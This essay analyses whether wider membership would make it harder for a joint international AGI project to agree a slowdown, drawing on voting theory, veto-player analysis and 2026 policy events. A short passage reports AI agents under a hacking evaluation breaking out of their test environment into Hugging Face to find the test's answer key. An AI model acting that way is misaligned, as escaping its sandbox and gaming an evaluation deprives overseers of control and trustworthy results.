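# Whether wider membership makes it harder for a joint AGI project to slow down or stop

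## What would a joint AGI project decide, and why might its membership matter?

A joint AGI project is a body through which several governments together build, fund or control the most advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Companies sometimes define it more narrowly. OpenAI counts as AGI a system that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Frontier AI usually means the most capable systems at a given time and the training runs that produce them. Private companies build these systems today, and joint projects exist only as proposals.

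The members of a joint AGI project would have to decide who pays, who can use the results, where to put the computers and when to hold back. Here, "slowdown" means any agreed restraint on frontier AI. Whether the members could agree on one depends partly on who they are. Some of the states that might join are "development-first", meaning that their stated priority in AI is access, growth and national capacity more than limits at the frontier. Many of them are in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific), but "development-first" describes a state's policy, not its region.

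### Three designs

*The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of papers from the research organisation Forethought, sets out one design, "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the international body that set up the first global communications satellite network. The United States would make day-to-day decisions, other member states would have real influence over a fairly small number of decisions, and non-members would get a share of the benefits. Forethought argues that most of the gains from an international project come from those few shared decisions, and that a narrow remit makes the plan more politically acceptable in Washington and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy. Forethought describes the series as closer to work in progress than its usual output. How wider membership affects restraint under this plan depends heavily on whether the other members share the decision to stop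 a training run.

A different group of proposals leaves the United States and China out. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose a partnership of mid-sized economies, which they call AI bridge powers. They start from a lopsided distribution of computing capacity: about 75% of the world's AI compute under US control, 15% under China's and 5% under the EU's. A mid-sized state can buy frontier AI from abroad and become dependent on the seller, or it can limit its use of foreign systems and fall behind. Going it alone costs too much. The memo's projections have the hardware for a leading computing cluster rising from $3 billion in 2025 to more than $20 billion in 2028, and the cost of one leading training run from half a billion to $6.6 billion. So these states should pool machines, data and people. (Of the 100 most-cited AI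 researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the two leaders.)

The memo's central thesis lists sovereignty, democratic values, competitiveness, growth, innovation and national security as the reasons to build, but not restraint. A partnership that starts behind the frontier also has an obvious reason to dislike pauses. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that a partnership would give its members a say in how models are trained and how fast work proceeds, which no customer of a foreign company has. But they concede that this does not make it "safety-leaning by default". They also expect the partnership to begin with a small group and admit more members as its institutions mature.

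The third design is global. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reported a plan for a deal among all major world powers, centred on a verified slowdown between the United States and China. Its backers want to stretch development that might otherwise take a single year over many years, perhaps a decade. This is closer to an arms-control treaty than to a shared laboratory, since companies in several countries would go on building, slowly and under inspection. One note in the Forethought series describes a plan in which the United States would pause frontier development for a month when AI crossed certain defined levels of capability, and call other nations together to draft treaties. Because the pause would come before the bargaining, it would not need a vote, though Forethought is unsure that enforcement would work.

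### The decisions, and how a group takes them

Three kinds of decision matter here, and 2026 supplied something close to an example of each.

The project's members might decide to pause training. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents for hacking ability when the agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test's answer key. Axios reported that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier-model development.

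Members might raise a safety threshold, the standard of demonstrated safety that a system must meet before the next step. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until "shared safety bars" exist. More concretely, Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies have taken adequate time to align and safeguard their models, as he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Requiring an outsider's agreement would raise the threshold for a company that could previously move on once its own staff were satisfied.

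Or they might withhold deployment, keeping a finished system from some or all of its users. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, European bodies gained access to Mythos on 2 June and lost it ten days later, when the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national. Washington saw the order as a precaution, but for a government that had just started using the model to find holes in its own software, it showed that the US controlled its access. Any joint project would include members who see a withheld system in each of these ways.

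A company or a single government made these decisions without a vote. In a joint project, the same decisions would go to the members, and the outcome would depend on the project's rules as well as its members' opinions.

The voting rule sets how many members must agree before a decision passes. In a project of ten states with one vote each, a simple majority is six. A supermajority is any required share above one half; at two thirds, seven of the ten must agree. Under consensus, a decision passes only if no member objects.

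If the members fail to agree, work either continues or stops by default, and which default applies matters as much as the number of votes required. Suppose the ten states decide by two thirds and work continues by default. Seven states must then vote for a pause, and any four can block it by doing nothing. If the same states keep the two-thirds rule but every large training run needs fresh approval, any four can stop a run.

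A veto player is a member whose agreement the others need in order to change the default. A safety veto is the power of one member, or of a minority, to stop a training run or a deployment. In the example, a group of four cautious states has a safety veto when runs need approval, but not when work continues by default. "Giving members a veto" can therefore have opposite effects on safety depending on the default, so proposals that use the phrase need to state the default.

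Members may also have vetoes in practice that the charter doesn't give them. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point to distributed training, a set of techniques that lets data centres in different countries work on the same training run. If a project trained its models that way, a member could presumably withdraw its own machines however the vote went, and the others would have to continue with less computing power. The newest of these techniques are still unproven at the scale of the largest models.

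### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

This was a mostly academic question until late July 2026, when 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). That is the launch-day count in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more people signed later. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines. They warned that automating AI research could push capabilities past anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They wanted the option of a pause but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace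 automated research* pointed out, did not ask for a pause itself.

The company heads went further on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the responses that followed over nine hours after Dario Amodei's essay appeared that morning. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer of the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needs pacing. Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details need work.

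Amodei explained the change of mind by saying that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents will do. Under the plan, outside evaluators first get employee-like access inside each company. Companies in democratic countries then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training, so even this plan does not include the strongest restraint a joint project might consider.

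ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) divides the international step into measures of increasing difficulty. The easiest to imagine is a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, is harder. A speed limit on AI that develops improved versions of itself is the hardest. A group of states might easily agree on the ban but never come close to agreeing on the speed limit, so whether they can agree on restraint depends on how much restraint is meant.

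The US government was not persuaded. On 13 September President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". He allowed that guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising things that won't happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, traces the refusal to the contest with China and describes Congress as divided and inactive at the time. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The companies kept pressing, and in November Amodei proposed principles for legislation (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

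The same administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models only three months earlier, so it was willing to hold back particular systems when it saw a threat to national security, even though it objected to a general slowdown. Still, that objection complicates the worry that less cautious newcomers would join a cautious core of founding states, because the most powerful founder of a US-led project would be a government that had recently rejected a slowdown.

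### Pax Silica, a coalition that already exists

If the United States wanted partners for such a project, it would probably look first to the states it already works with on AI. Many of them belong to Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its founding declaration with the United States (Lokmat Times, *US forms Pax Silica with allies*). Greece, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined before India, which signed on 20 February 2026 (Arab News, *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI*, 2026). By June the coalition had 24 members (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026).

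Pax Silica aims to build more AI in friendly countries. Its declared aim, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, is for "economic value and growth" to flow through every level of the AI supply chain. Pax Silica has grown quickly around a goal that states prioritizing AI development already share, so its growth is poor evidence that those states would agree to restrain that development.

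On 15 November, ten of the countries participating in Pax Silica, including India, signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains* (2026) reports that they agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and undertook to protect them together. Working groups are to follow in areas ranging from innovation policy to supply-chain cooperation and resilience. The declaration awards no contracts and gives no member automatic access to controlled technology, according to MakhanaMornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026). Neither account mentions a vote on training runs, a safety threshold or any power to hold back a model. On that evidence, Pax Silica can coordinate supply and security but has no means of slowing or stopping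 AI development. A joint AGI project that grew out of it would have to write its rules for a pause from scratch, among members who had joined for other reasons.

### Two claims about wider membership

Two opposed views exist on how admitting development-first states would affect a joint project's ability to slow down. None of the proposals above is mainly about this question, so the case for each view has to be assembled from work on related questions.

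On one view, wider membership makes a pause harder to agree on. New members join for access and growth, and a pause would delay both. Each therefore has a reason to vote against a pause or to demand an exemption in return for its support, and the more such members there are, the more of them a cautious government has to persuade. The closest published argument is Forethought's case for giving other states a say in only a few decisions so that the project doesn't get bogged down. But that case is about deadlock in general, which can delay a training run as easily as a pause, so it supports this view only where work continues by default.

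On the other view, wider membership helps a project slow down or stop because more states back the decision, it has more legitimacy, and it covers more of the world. The argument about coverage is the most developed. Amodei argues that a slowdown among democracies can last only as long as their lead over everyone else, because after that the projects that kept going pull ahead. A pause that covers more of the world can last longer. Forethought makes an argument about legitimacy. It says the first project to build AGI may become a de facto world government, and concludes that a coalition of democracies should build it, under interim arrangements and with credible reassurances to outsiders about their sovereignty. States that had no part in a decision to withhold AI from them have little reason to respect it, as Europe's brief experience with Mythos suggests.

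The argument from reach is weakened by the fact that Amodei mainly has China in mind as the rival, and admitting India or the Emirates would not bind China to a pause. Admitting new members would help to the extent that they might otherwise host the training that a pause forbids, or sell to those who do, and this will vary a good deal from state to state.

The two views also conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns how likely members are to vote for a slowdown and the other concerns how much a slowdown would achieve if they did. A larger project might well pause less often but with greater effect.

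## When does adding members make a slowdown harder to agree?

Adding members would make a project pause less often if a pause needed the new members' votes and they were less willing than the founders to vote for one. If either condition changes, the result can reverse, as a small example shows.

Ten states start a project and later admit ten more. Four of the newcomers favour a pause in training and six don't. Every state has one vote.

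In Case A, work continues by default, and a pause needs two thirds of the votes. Seven of the ten founders favour the pause, so it passes with 70% before the newcomers arrive. Afterwards eleven of the twenty members (55%) favour it, and it fails because it is three votes short of the fourteen it needs. If the project decided by simple majority, the pause would pass both before and after the newcomers joined.

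In Case B, only three founders favour a pause, and work stops unless two thirds of the members vote to continue. Before enlargement, the other seven founders vote to continue, so the training run goes ahead. When the same newcomers join, with the same opinions, thirteen of the twenty members vote to continue. That is 65%, one vote short of the threshold, so work stops.

Each set of founders could also have had the other default:

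| Founders who favour a pause | What needs two thirds | Ten founders | Ten founders and ten newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 (Case A) | Pausing | 7 of 10 to pause: work stops | 11 of 20 to pause: work continues |
| 7 of 10 | Continuing | 3 of 10 to continue: work stops | 9 of 20 to continue: work stops |
| 3 of 10 | Pausing | 3 of 10 to pause: work continues | 7 of 20 to pause: work continues |
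| 3 of 10 (Case B) | Continuing | 7 of 10 to continue: work continues | 13 of 20 to continue: work stops |

The newcomers change the outcome in two cases, and in both the project returns to its default. Support after enlargement is the average of the founders' and newcomers' support, weighted by their numbers. If 40% of the newcomers favour pausing, they lower support in a founding group at 70% and raise it in one at 30%. Both shifts bring support closer to 50%, leaving neither side with two thirds.

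Adding members doesn't always make a pause harder to agree. If six of ten founders and nine of ten newcomers favoured one, enlargement would turn a proposal that failed with 60% into one that passed with 75%. The effect depends on how the newcomers compare with the existing members. A group in which four states out of ten want to pause is less cautious than the founders of Case A but more cautious than those of Case B, so we can't infer much from a candidate being "pro-development" until we know which members it would join.

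### Size on its own

Even if the newcomers are exactly like the founders, adding them can make a supermajority harder to reach. Baldwin and Widgren (2003), in *The Draft Constitutional Treaty’s Voting Reform Dilemma*, measured this for the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote on laws. They assumed that every government was equally likely to vote yes or no, and used a computer to count the share of all possible vote combinations that would pass a proposal. The share was 21.9% with the six original members, 7.8% with fifteen, and 2.1% with twenty-seven under the rules then due to take effect.

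The explanation lies in how many combinations of states can pass or block a proposal. Under a 50% rule, any group of states that can pass a proposal by voting yes can also block it by voting no, so new members add winning and blocking combinations in the same proportion. Under a 60% rule, there are more ways to assemble a blocking 41% than a winning 60%, and the gap widens with every member. If each state in the ten-plus-ten example voted by coin toss, the chance of a two-thirds yes vote would fall from 17% with ten members to 6% with twenty. The chance of a simple majority would rise from 38% to 41%, because ties become rarer.

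Baldwin and Widgren's measure treats each government's vote as a coin toss, and they call it crude. They warned of paralysis in an enlarged Union, but *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council* (Ehin, 2025) reports that fears of gridlock after ten countries joined in 2004 proved unfounded. Their result also depends on the coin-toss assumption more than it seems to. If each state instead has an 80% chance of favouring a pause, the chance of reaching two thirds rises with size, from 88% among ten members to 91% among twenty. This is because the share in favour tends to be closer to its average in a larger group, so a threshold above that average gets harder to reach as members join, and one below it gets easier. Adding members therefore makes it harder to agree on a pause that divides governments, and slightly easier to agree on one that most of them want.

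### Veto players and the least willing member

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) analyzed this more generally in terms of veto players and the default, or "status quo". Each veto player prefers some set of outcomes to the default, and only an outcome in all of those sets can replace it. Political scientists call the overlap of these sets the "winset". Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but can't enlarge it, because the new player must also prefer any outcome in it to the default.

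Whether a new member shrinks the range of pauses that everyone would accept depends on the length that member prefers. Suppose a pause can last from zero to twelve months, work continues by default, and every member has a veto. The founders' preferred lengths range from two months to ten, and each founder prefers whichever option is closer to its own ideal. The founder who wants two months prefers any pause shorter than four months to no pause, because a four-month pause is as far from its ideal as no pause is. The other founders would accept longer pauses, so the least willing founder alone limits the pauses that everyone prefers to the default to those shorter than four months.

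If the project admits a state that wants a three-month pause, the limit stays at four months, because that state would accept anything under six. The project could admit twenty such states, each with a full veto, and the limit would still be four. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls this absorption, because a new veto player whose position lies within the existing range changes nothing. But a newcomer that wants only one month would accept nothing longer than two, so the limit would fall to two. If a newcomer wants no pause at all, the members can't agree on one of any length.

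But if one founder already opposes any pause, the founders could not have agreed to one even before anyone else joined. This is a real possibility for a project led by the United States, whose president had just dismissed a slowdown. In such a project, admitting a sceptical newcomer would not make a pause any harder to agree, so excluding it for that reason would achieve nothing.

On the same line, the result changes if the default is different. Suppose training stops for twelve months unless every member agrees to a shorter pause. The founder who wants ten months then limits how far the pause can be shortened, because it will accept only pauses of eight to twelve months. A newcomer that wants one month would accept almost any reduction, so it has no reason to use its veto. A veto therefore lets a development-first state obstruct a pause when work continues by default, but doesn't help it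 shorten one when work stops by default.

The length of a pause also depends on who proposes it. Tsebelis shows that a player who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets the outcome it likes best among those the others will accept. With only the founders, a chair who wanted six months would propose a pause just short of four, and a chair who wanted two would propose two. After the one-month newcomer joins, either chair has to settle for something under two. The chair who wanted six loses about two months and the other loses hardly anything, so the newcomer most affects a chair who hoped to use control of the agenda to get a longer pause.

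The absorption rule still holds when negotiations cover more than the length of a pause, as real ones do, but it becomes more demanding. The issues can be treated as the dimensions of a map, with a point for each member's ideal outcome, so that members prefer whichever option is closer to their point. A boundary halfway between a proposal and the default, at right angles to the line joining them, then separates members who prefer the proposal from those who prefer the default. If all the existing veto players prefer the proposal, they are all on its side of the boundary, and so is the whole area they enclose. A newcomer whose ideal outcome lies in that area therefore prefers the proposal too.

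A newcomer can be within the founders' range on each issue and still be outside the area enclosed by their positions. Suppose the founders who want short pauses also want to share little computing power with other members, and those who want long pauses want to share a lot. A newcomer that wants a short pause and a lot of sharing is outside that area, and its veto can rule out packages that the founders would have accepted. A state that joins a project for access seems fairly likely to want this combination.

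Under a two-thirds rule, no single member has a veto, but the result still depends on one member's position. If the states are ranked from most to least willing to pause, the seventh of ten founders decides, because the six more willing states will also support any pause it accepts. Among twenty members, the fourteenth decides. In Case A, the seventh founder favoured a pause but the fourteenth member of the enlarged project does not, so enlargement prevents a pause. Newcomers do not change the result if the state in the deciding place holds the same view as before, however extreme some of them may be.

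Newcomers that would never vote for a pause also raise the share of the other members who must agree to one. Tsebelis observes that a party which always votes no turns a simple majority into a stricter requirement for everyone else. In a parliament of six equal parties, a motion that needs four votes then needs four of the remaining five. Suppose the six unwilling newcomers in the example would always vote against a pause. A pause needs fourteen votes and there are only fourteen other members, so every founder and every willing newcomer must vote for it. Before enlargement, a pause could pass with three founders dissenting. Now any founder can block it alone, although no unwilling newcomer can.

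Rules on abstention can undo some of this. If four of the nine opponents in Case A abstained, and the rule required two thirds of the votes cast, the pause would pass with eleven votes out of sixteen (69%). If the rule required two thirds of all members, the abstentions would count as opposition. The Council of the EU treats abstentions both ways. Ehin explains that an abstention counts as a vote against when ministers decide by qualified majority, but does not prevent a decision that requires unanimity. Governments that dislike a pause but don't want to be seen blocking it would probably welcome the option to abstain.

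Tsebelis's theory assumes that members judge each outcome on its merits, so it leaves out bargains in which a reluctant state accepts a longer pause in return for something else. The theory also doesn't imply that deadlock is bad, since, as Tsebelis notes, whether stability is desirable depends on whether one likes the status quo. If members adopt a pause with no end date, the pause becomes the status quo, and every additional veto player makes it harder to lift.

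### When everyone has to agree

Adding members hinders agreement on a slowdown most when decisions must be unanimous, and a joint project might well adopt that rule. Security bodies are more likely than others to require unanimity, according to *Lit review of some international organisations* (rosehadshar, 2026), an informal research note for Forethought.

If each of *n* members independently agrees to a proposal with probability *p*, the chance that all of them agree is *pⁿ*. When *p* is 0.95, ten members all agree with probability 0.60, twenty with probability 0.36 and thirty with probability 0.21. The probability falls even though newcomers are as likely to agree as the founders, because each additional member might refuse.

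If a pause needs unanimity, tripling the membership therefore takes it from somewhat likely to unlikely. If a training run needs unanimity, the same calculation gives the chance that nobody blocks the run. At least one member would block it 40% of the time in a project of ten, and 79% of the time in a project of thirty. Adding members would then make a run easier to stop, which should appeal to safety advocates who object to the first result.

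In practice, some members are less likely to agree than others, and one reluctant state can lower the chance of unanimity more than many willing ones. If the ten founders admit one member with a 0.3 chance of agreeing, the chance of unanimity drops from 0.60 to 0.18, which is lower than the 0.21 they would have after admitting twenty members with a 0.95 chance each. The number of new members is therefore a poor guide to how much an enlargement would reduce the chance of agreement.

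The assumption of independence matters even more. Governments read the same reports, see the same accidents and listen to the same allies. If all members always took the same view, the chance of unanimous support would be 0.95 whether there were ten of them or a hundred. More realistically, suppose that half the time an alarming event makes every member certain to support a pause, and the other half of the time each independently supports it with probability 0.9. Each member's overall probability is still 0.95, but the chance of unanimous support is now 0.67 among ten members and 0.52 among thirty, so most of the effect of size disappears. The number of members matters less when the evidence of danger is stronger and more widely shared among them.

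Blocs have a similar effect. If twenty newcomers always voted together, they would count as one extra member, and the chance of unanimity would be 0.57. The bloc's leader would then have a good deal of power. Negatively correlated votes make unanimity less likely than the formula implies, as when two rivals join and each tends to oppose whatever the other supports.

States accept these odds because a veto protects them from being outvoted. Posner and Sykes, two legal scholars whose work rosehadshar summarises, argue that a higher threshold makes decisions slower and harder to reach but leaves fewer states for the others to exploit. They also predict that groups of similar states will choose lower thresholds than mixed groups. If so, enlargement may also change the voting rule. Founders who trusted one another with a simple majority might want two thirds once less familiar states had joined,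 and the newcomers might ask for the same protection. In Case A, that change would be enough to defeat the pause.

### Honest mistakes in both directions

Even members who all want the same thing might go wrong because they judge a risk differently. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any one member can act alone. In one example, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by spraying aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the other cools the planet anyway because it thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

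In their model, an initiative has a true value, which may be negative. Each agent sees that value plus a random error and acts if the result looks positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. If *p* is that probability, the chance that at least one of *N* agents goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*, which is about 50% with four agents, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty. No agent in the model is selfish or biased towards action. The initiative goes ahead whenever the highest estimate is positive, and the highest estimate tends to rise as agents are added.

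This is a good argument for wide membership. Outside a joint project, each state able to train a frontier system can go ahead alone, and a dangerous run happens if any of them misjudges the risk. Bringing in such a state removes one source of error, provided it respects the project's decisions. The argument doesn't apply to a state that could not have trained a frontier system. Admitting that state might be worthwhile for other reasons, but it does not change *N*.

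If every member of the project can block an initiative, the unilateralist's curse works in reverse, and the most pessimistic estimate decides. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld agreed to release if everything wept for him. One giantess refused, so he was not released. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed, so a training run with a true value of +1 would be mistakenly vetoed 82% of the time with ten members and 97% with twenty. A pause with a true value of +1 would be vetoed just as often if every member could block it.

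How worrying this is depends on which mistake is worse. A project can reconsider a vetoed training run next month, but it may be unable to take back a system it has released or lost control of. Bostrom and colleagues say the curse is worse when an action is irreversible. That is a reason to tolerate too many vetoes on training and too few on pausing, at least up to a point. A project that blocked four out of five good runs would quickly fall behind outsiders, and its members would presumably start to question their membership.

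Bostrom and colleagues offer several remedies. Members can pool their evidence before they decide. Each member can also ask what it would believe if its own estimate were decisive, and lower that estimate accordingly. In one version of their model, an agent should act alone only if it estimates the initiative's value at more than +0.54 when there are two agents, or more than +1 when there are four. Or the group can take a majority vote, which in effect follows the median estimate and ignores the extremes. In their simulation with five agents, majority voting came close to the result all-knowing agents would achieve.

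Bostrom and colleagues then ask who should have a vote, which is close to asking who should be a member. Limiting the vote to those able to act is simple, but it may skew the result towards enthusiasts, because some states lack the ability only as a result of having looked at the technology earlier, thought it a bad idea and never invested. On moral grounds, the vote might also extend to everyone the decision would affect. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a country that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They see a case for excluding it, since it would influence what the others do without giving up any freedom of its own. For a joint project, willingness to abide by the vote looks like a better test of membership than enthusiasm for AI. A development-first state that argues against every pause but complies with those that are agreed is a more useful member than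 a cautious state that reserves the right to leave.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply, argues from the historical record that acting without general consent has usually turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents and mavericks have produced much of what people now regard as progress. But they answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that earlier societies suppressed individual initiative so heavily that more of it may have helped. The objection is weaker for frontier AI than for leaked documents or unpopular science, because one bad outcome could outweigh many good ones.

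### Would more members judge the risk better?

The seven founders who wanted a pause in Case A may have been wrong, though the case presented them as the reasonable ones when the newcomers outvoted them. If a larger group judges danger more accurately, some of the pauses it rejects will be unnecessary, and it may insist on necessary ones that a small group of founders would have missed.

The classic support for this hope is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same independent chance of being right, and that chance is above 50%, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority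 of a group of eleven is right 75% of the time, and a majority of a group of twenty-one is right 83% of the time. The unilateralist's curse involves the same scattered judgments, but unilateral action and vetoes depend on those at the ends of the range, while a majority vote depends on the middle, where errors cancel out.

Each condition could fail in a joint project, and independence is the most doubtful. Voters who never speak to one another still share evidence, and if it is misleading, it can lead them all to the same mistake. Adding voters who rely on the same evidence can't make the group more accurate than that evidence allows. If all twenty governments relied on a single safety report from the laboratory that trained the model, the last ten would add almost nothing. They would add much more if they brought their own evaluators and tests. To benefit from more members, the project would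 therefore have to let newcomers examine its systems, which some founders may be reluctant to allow for security reasons.

Adding members can also make a group worse at judging risk if the newcomers are much less competent. If eleven members are each right about a risk 70% of the time, their majority is right 92% of the time. Adding ten newcomers who are right 65% of the time raises that figure to about 95%, even though average competence falls. Adding ten who are right only 55% of the time lowers it to 89%. Moderately less competent members help because their errors tend to cancel out, but members who are close to guessing do harm. A shortage of technical staff can be fixed, however, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody may know in advance which members are less competent. Founders with a large stake in building AI aren't obviously the best judges of when to stop.

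The theorem also concerns majority votes, and stricter rules can behave quite differently. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models juries that must be unanimous to convict. If jurors vote strategically, such juries can make many wrongful convictions as well as many wrongful acquittals, even though one would expect unanimity to protect the innocent. A strategic juror knows that her vote matters only if everyone else has voted to convict, in which case the defendant is probably guilty, so she may vote to convict despite her own doubts. The chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise with the size of the jury.

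A project in which training needs unanimous approval has the same structure, with approval of a dangerous system taking the place of a wrongful conviction. A small state with a worry might reason that nineteen other governments can't all have missed something, and keep quiet. Bostrom and colleagues recommend similar discounting to prevent excessive vetoes. If members discounted their own worries enough, giving each of them a veto could protect much less than it appears to. But there are reasons to doubt they would go that far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters may not think strategically at all, that discussion before a vote can make strategic voting less likely, and that people often want to express their sincere view. A government that has to answer to its own public for approving a dangerous system has a further reason to speak up.

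Finally, the theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is such a question, and a larger group of competent judges should be better at answering it. But deciding whether a year's delay is worth the lost growth depends partly on values. Two governments might agree that a system carries a 1% risk of disaster and still vote differently, because one of them has hundreds of millions of poor citizens who would gain from faster growth. Admitting more states like that would change how much danger the project would accept, without making it worse at judging danger.

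## Are the states that might join more opposed to slowing AI than those already inside?

Judging by what governments said in autumn 2026, most states that might join a joint project are no more opposed to a slowdown than the United States, its most likely founder. Some look more opposed than Canada, Germany or the Nordic countries. The comparison is rough because hardly any government has said how it would vote on a pause. The evidence consists of speeches, joint declarations and opinion surveys, which measure slightly different things.

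### Speeches at the United Nations

The best evidence comes from national leaders' speeches at the UN General Assembly in late September, ten days after the company heads called for a slowdown. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI that week, up from three in 2017. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened the debate by calling for "the responsible pacing of AI", which gave the leaders a specific call to respond to.

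Nigeria's response best fits the worry that new members would oppose slowing AI. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Vice President Kashim Shettima told the Assembly, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reads this as resistance to a risk-first approach. The whole passage is milder than its first sentence (Premium Times, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026). Shettima compared AI to a knife, which an assailant can use to kill and a surgeon can use to save a life, and blamed much of the anxiety about AI on distrust between people. He invited the world to work with young Nigerians on directing AI towards good ends. The passage doesn't mention pauses, safety thresholds or limits on training. It suggests that Nigeria would need a good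 deal of persuading, but not that it would always refuse.

In the same speech, Nigeria committed to net-zero emissions by 2060, with gas as a transitional fuel, and asked for climate finance. So it has accepted a long-term limit in another field where it puts development first. It also demanded at least two permanent seats for Africa on the UN Security Council, with a veto for as long as the other permanent members have one. Nigeria might well expect equal rights in an AI project too, and refuse to join with fewer than the founders have.

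Pakistan came closest to addressing a slowdown directly. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September that Pakistan takes calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Jahangir and Hendrix explain that he feared a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control access to the technology. Dar also urged human control over AI and backed a China-led initiative for cooperation, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). His objection concerns who runs a slowdown, so Pakistan might support a pause it had helped to decide on but oppose the same pause if Washington and its allies announced it.

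India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and ways of deploying them. Whether that conflicts with a slowdown depends on what the slowdown covers. If members paused only the project's own training run, India could vote for the pause and keep building models at home. If they also had to stop national training runs above a certain size, India would be voting to limit the right Jaishankar defended. For now, such a limit would probably not affect India, because its subsidised public pool of computing power has only about 18,000 specialised chips, according to Sharma and Munga (2026) in *South-South AI Collaboration*, which is small compared with the clusters of the leading companies.

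Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) think that wider adoption is a more immediate concern for India than a slowdown, since India is not yet pushing the frontier. That sounds more like indifference than opposition, which would matter in a vote because an indifferent government can abstain, follow its allies or trade its vote for something it cares about more.

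Argentina opposed limits in principle. President Javier Milei argued that government control over AI innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He promised not to regulate pre-emptively, and offered tax incentives as well as limited liability for companies operating AI agents. His objection to state control seems to owe little to Argentina's level of development. The US government is the closest to him on this question, so anyone trying to identify likely opponents of a pause should probably consider governments' views on regulation as well as their countries' income.

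Other governments asked for more regulation. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, said a common legal framework was "long overdue" and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN. He said that failing to regulate them would be "an unforgivable historical omission". *Lula x Trump* (Pizarro, 2026) describes the two presidents' positions as diametrically opposed and includes AI regulation among their disagreements. Lula did not say whether the race should slow down or only follow better rules, but his complaint about it suggests he might vote for a pause.

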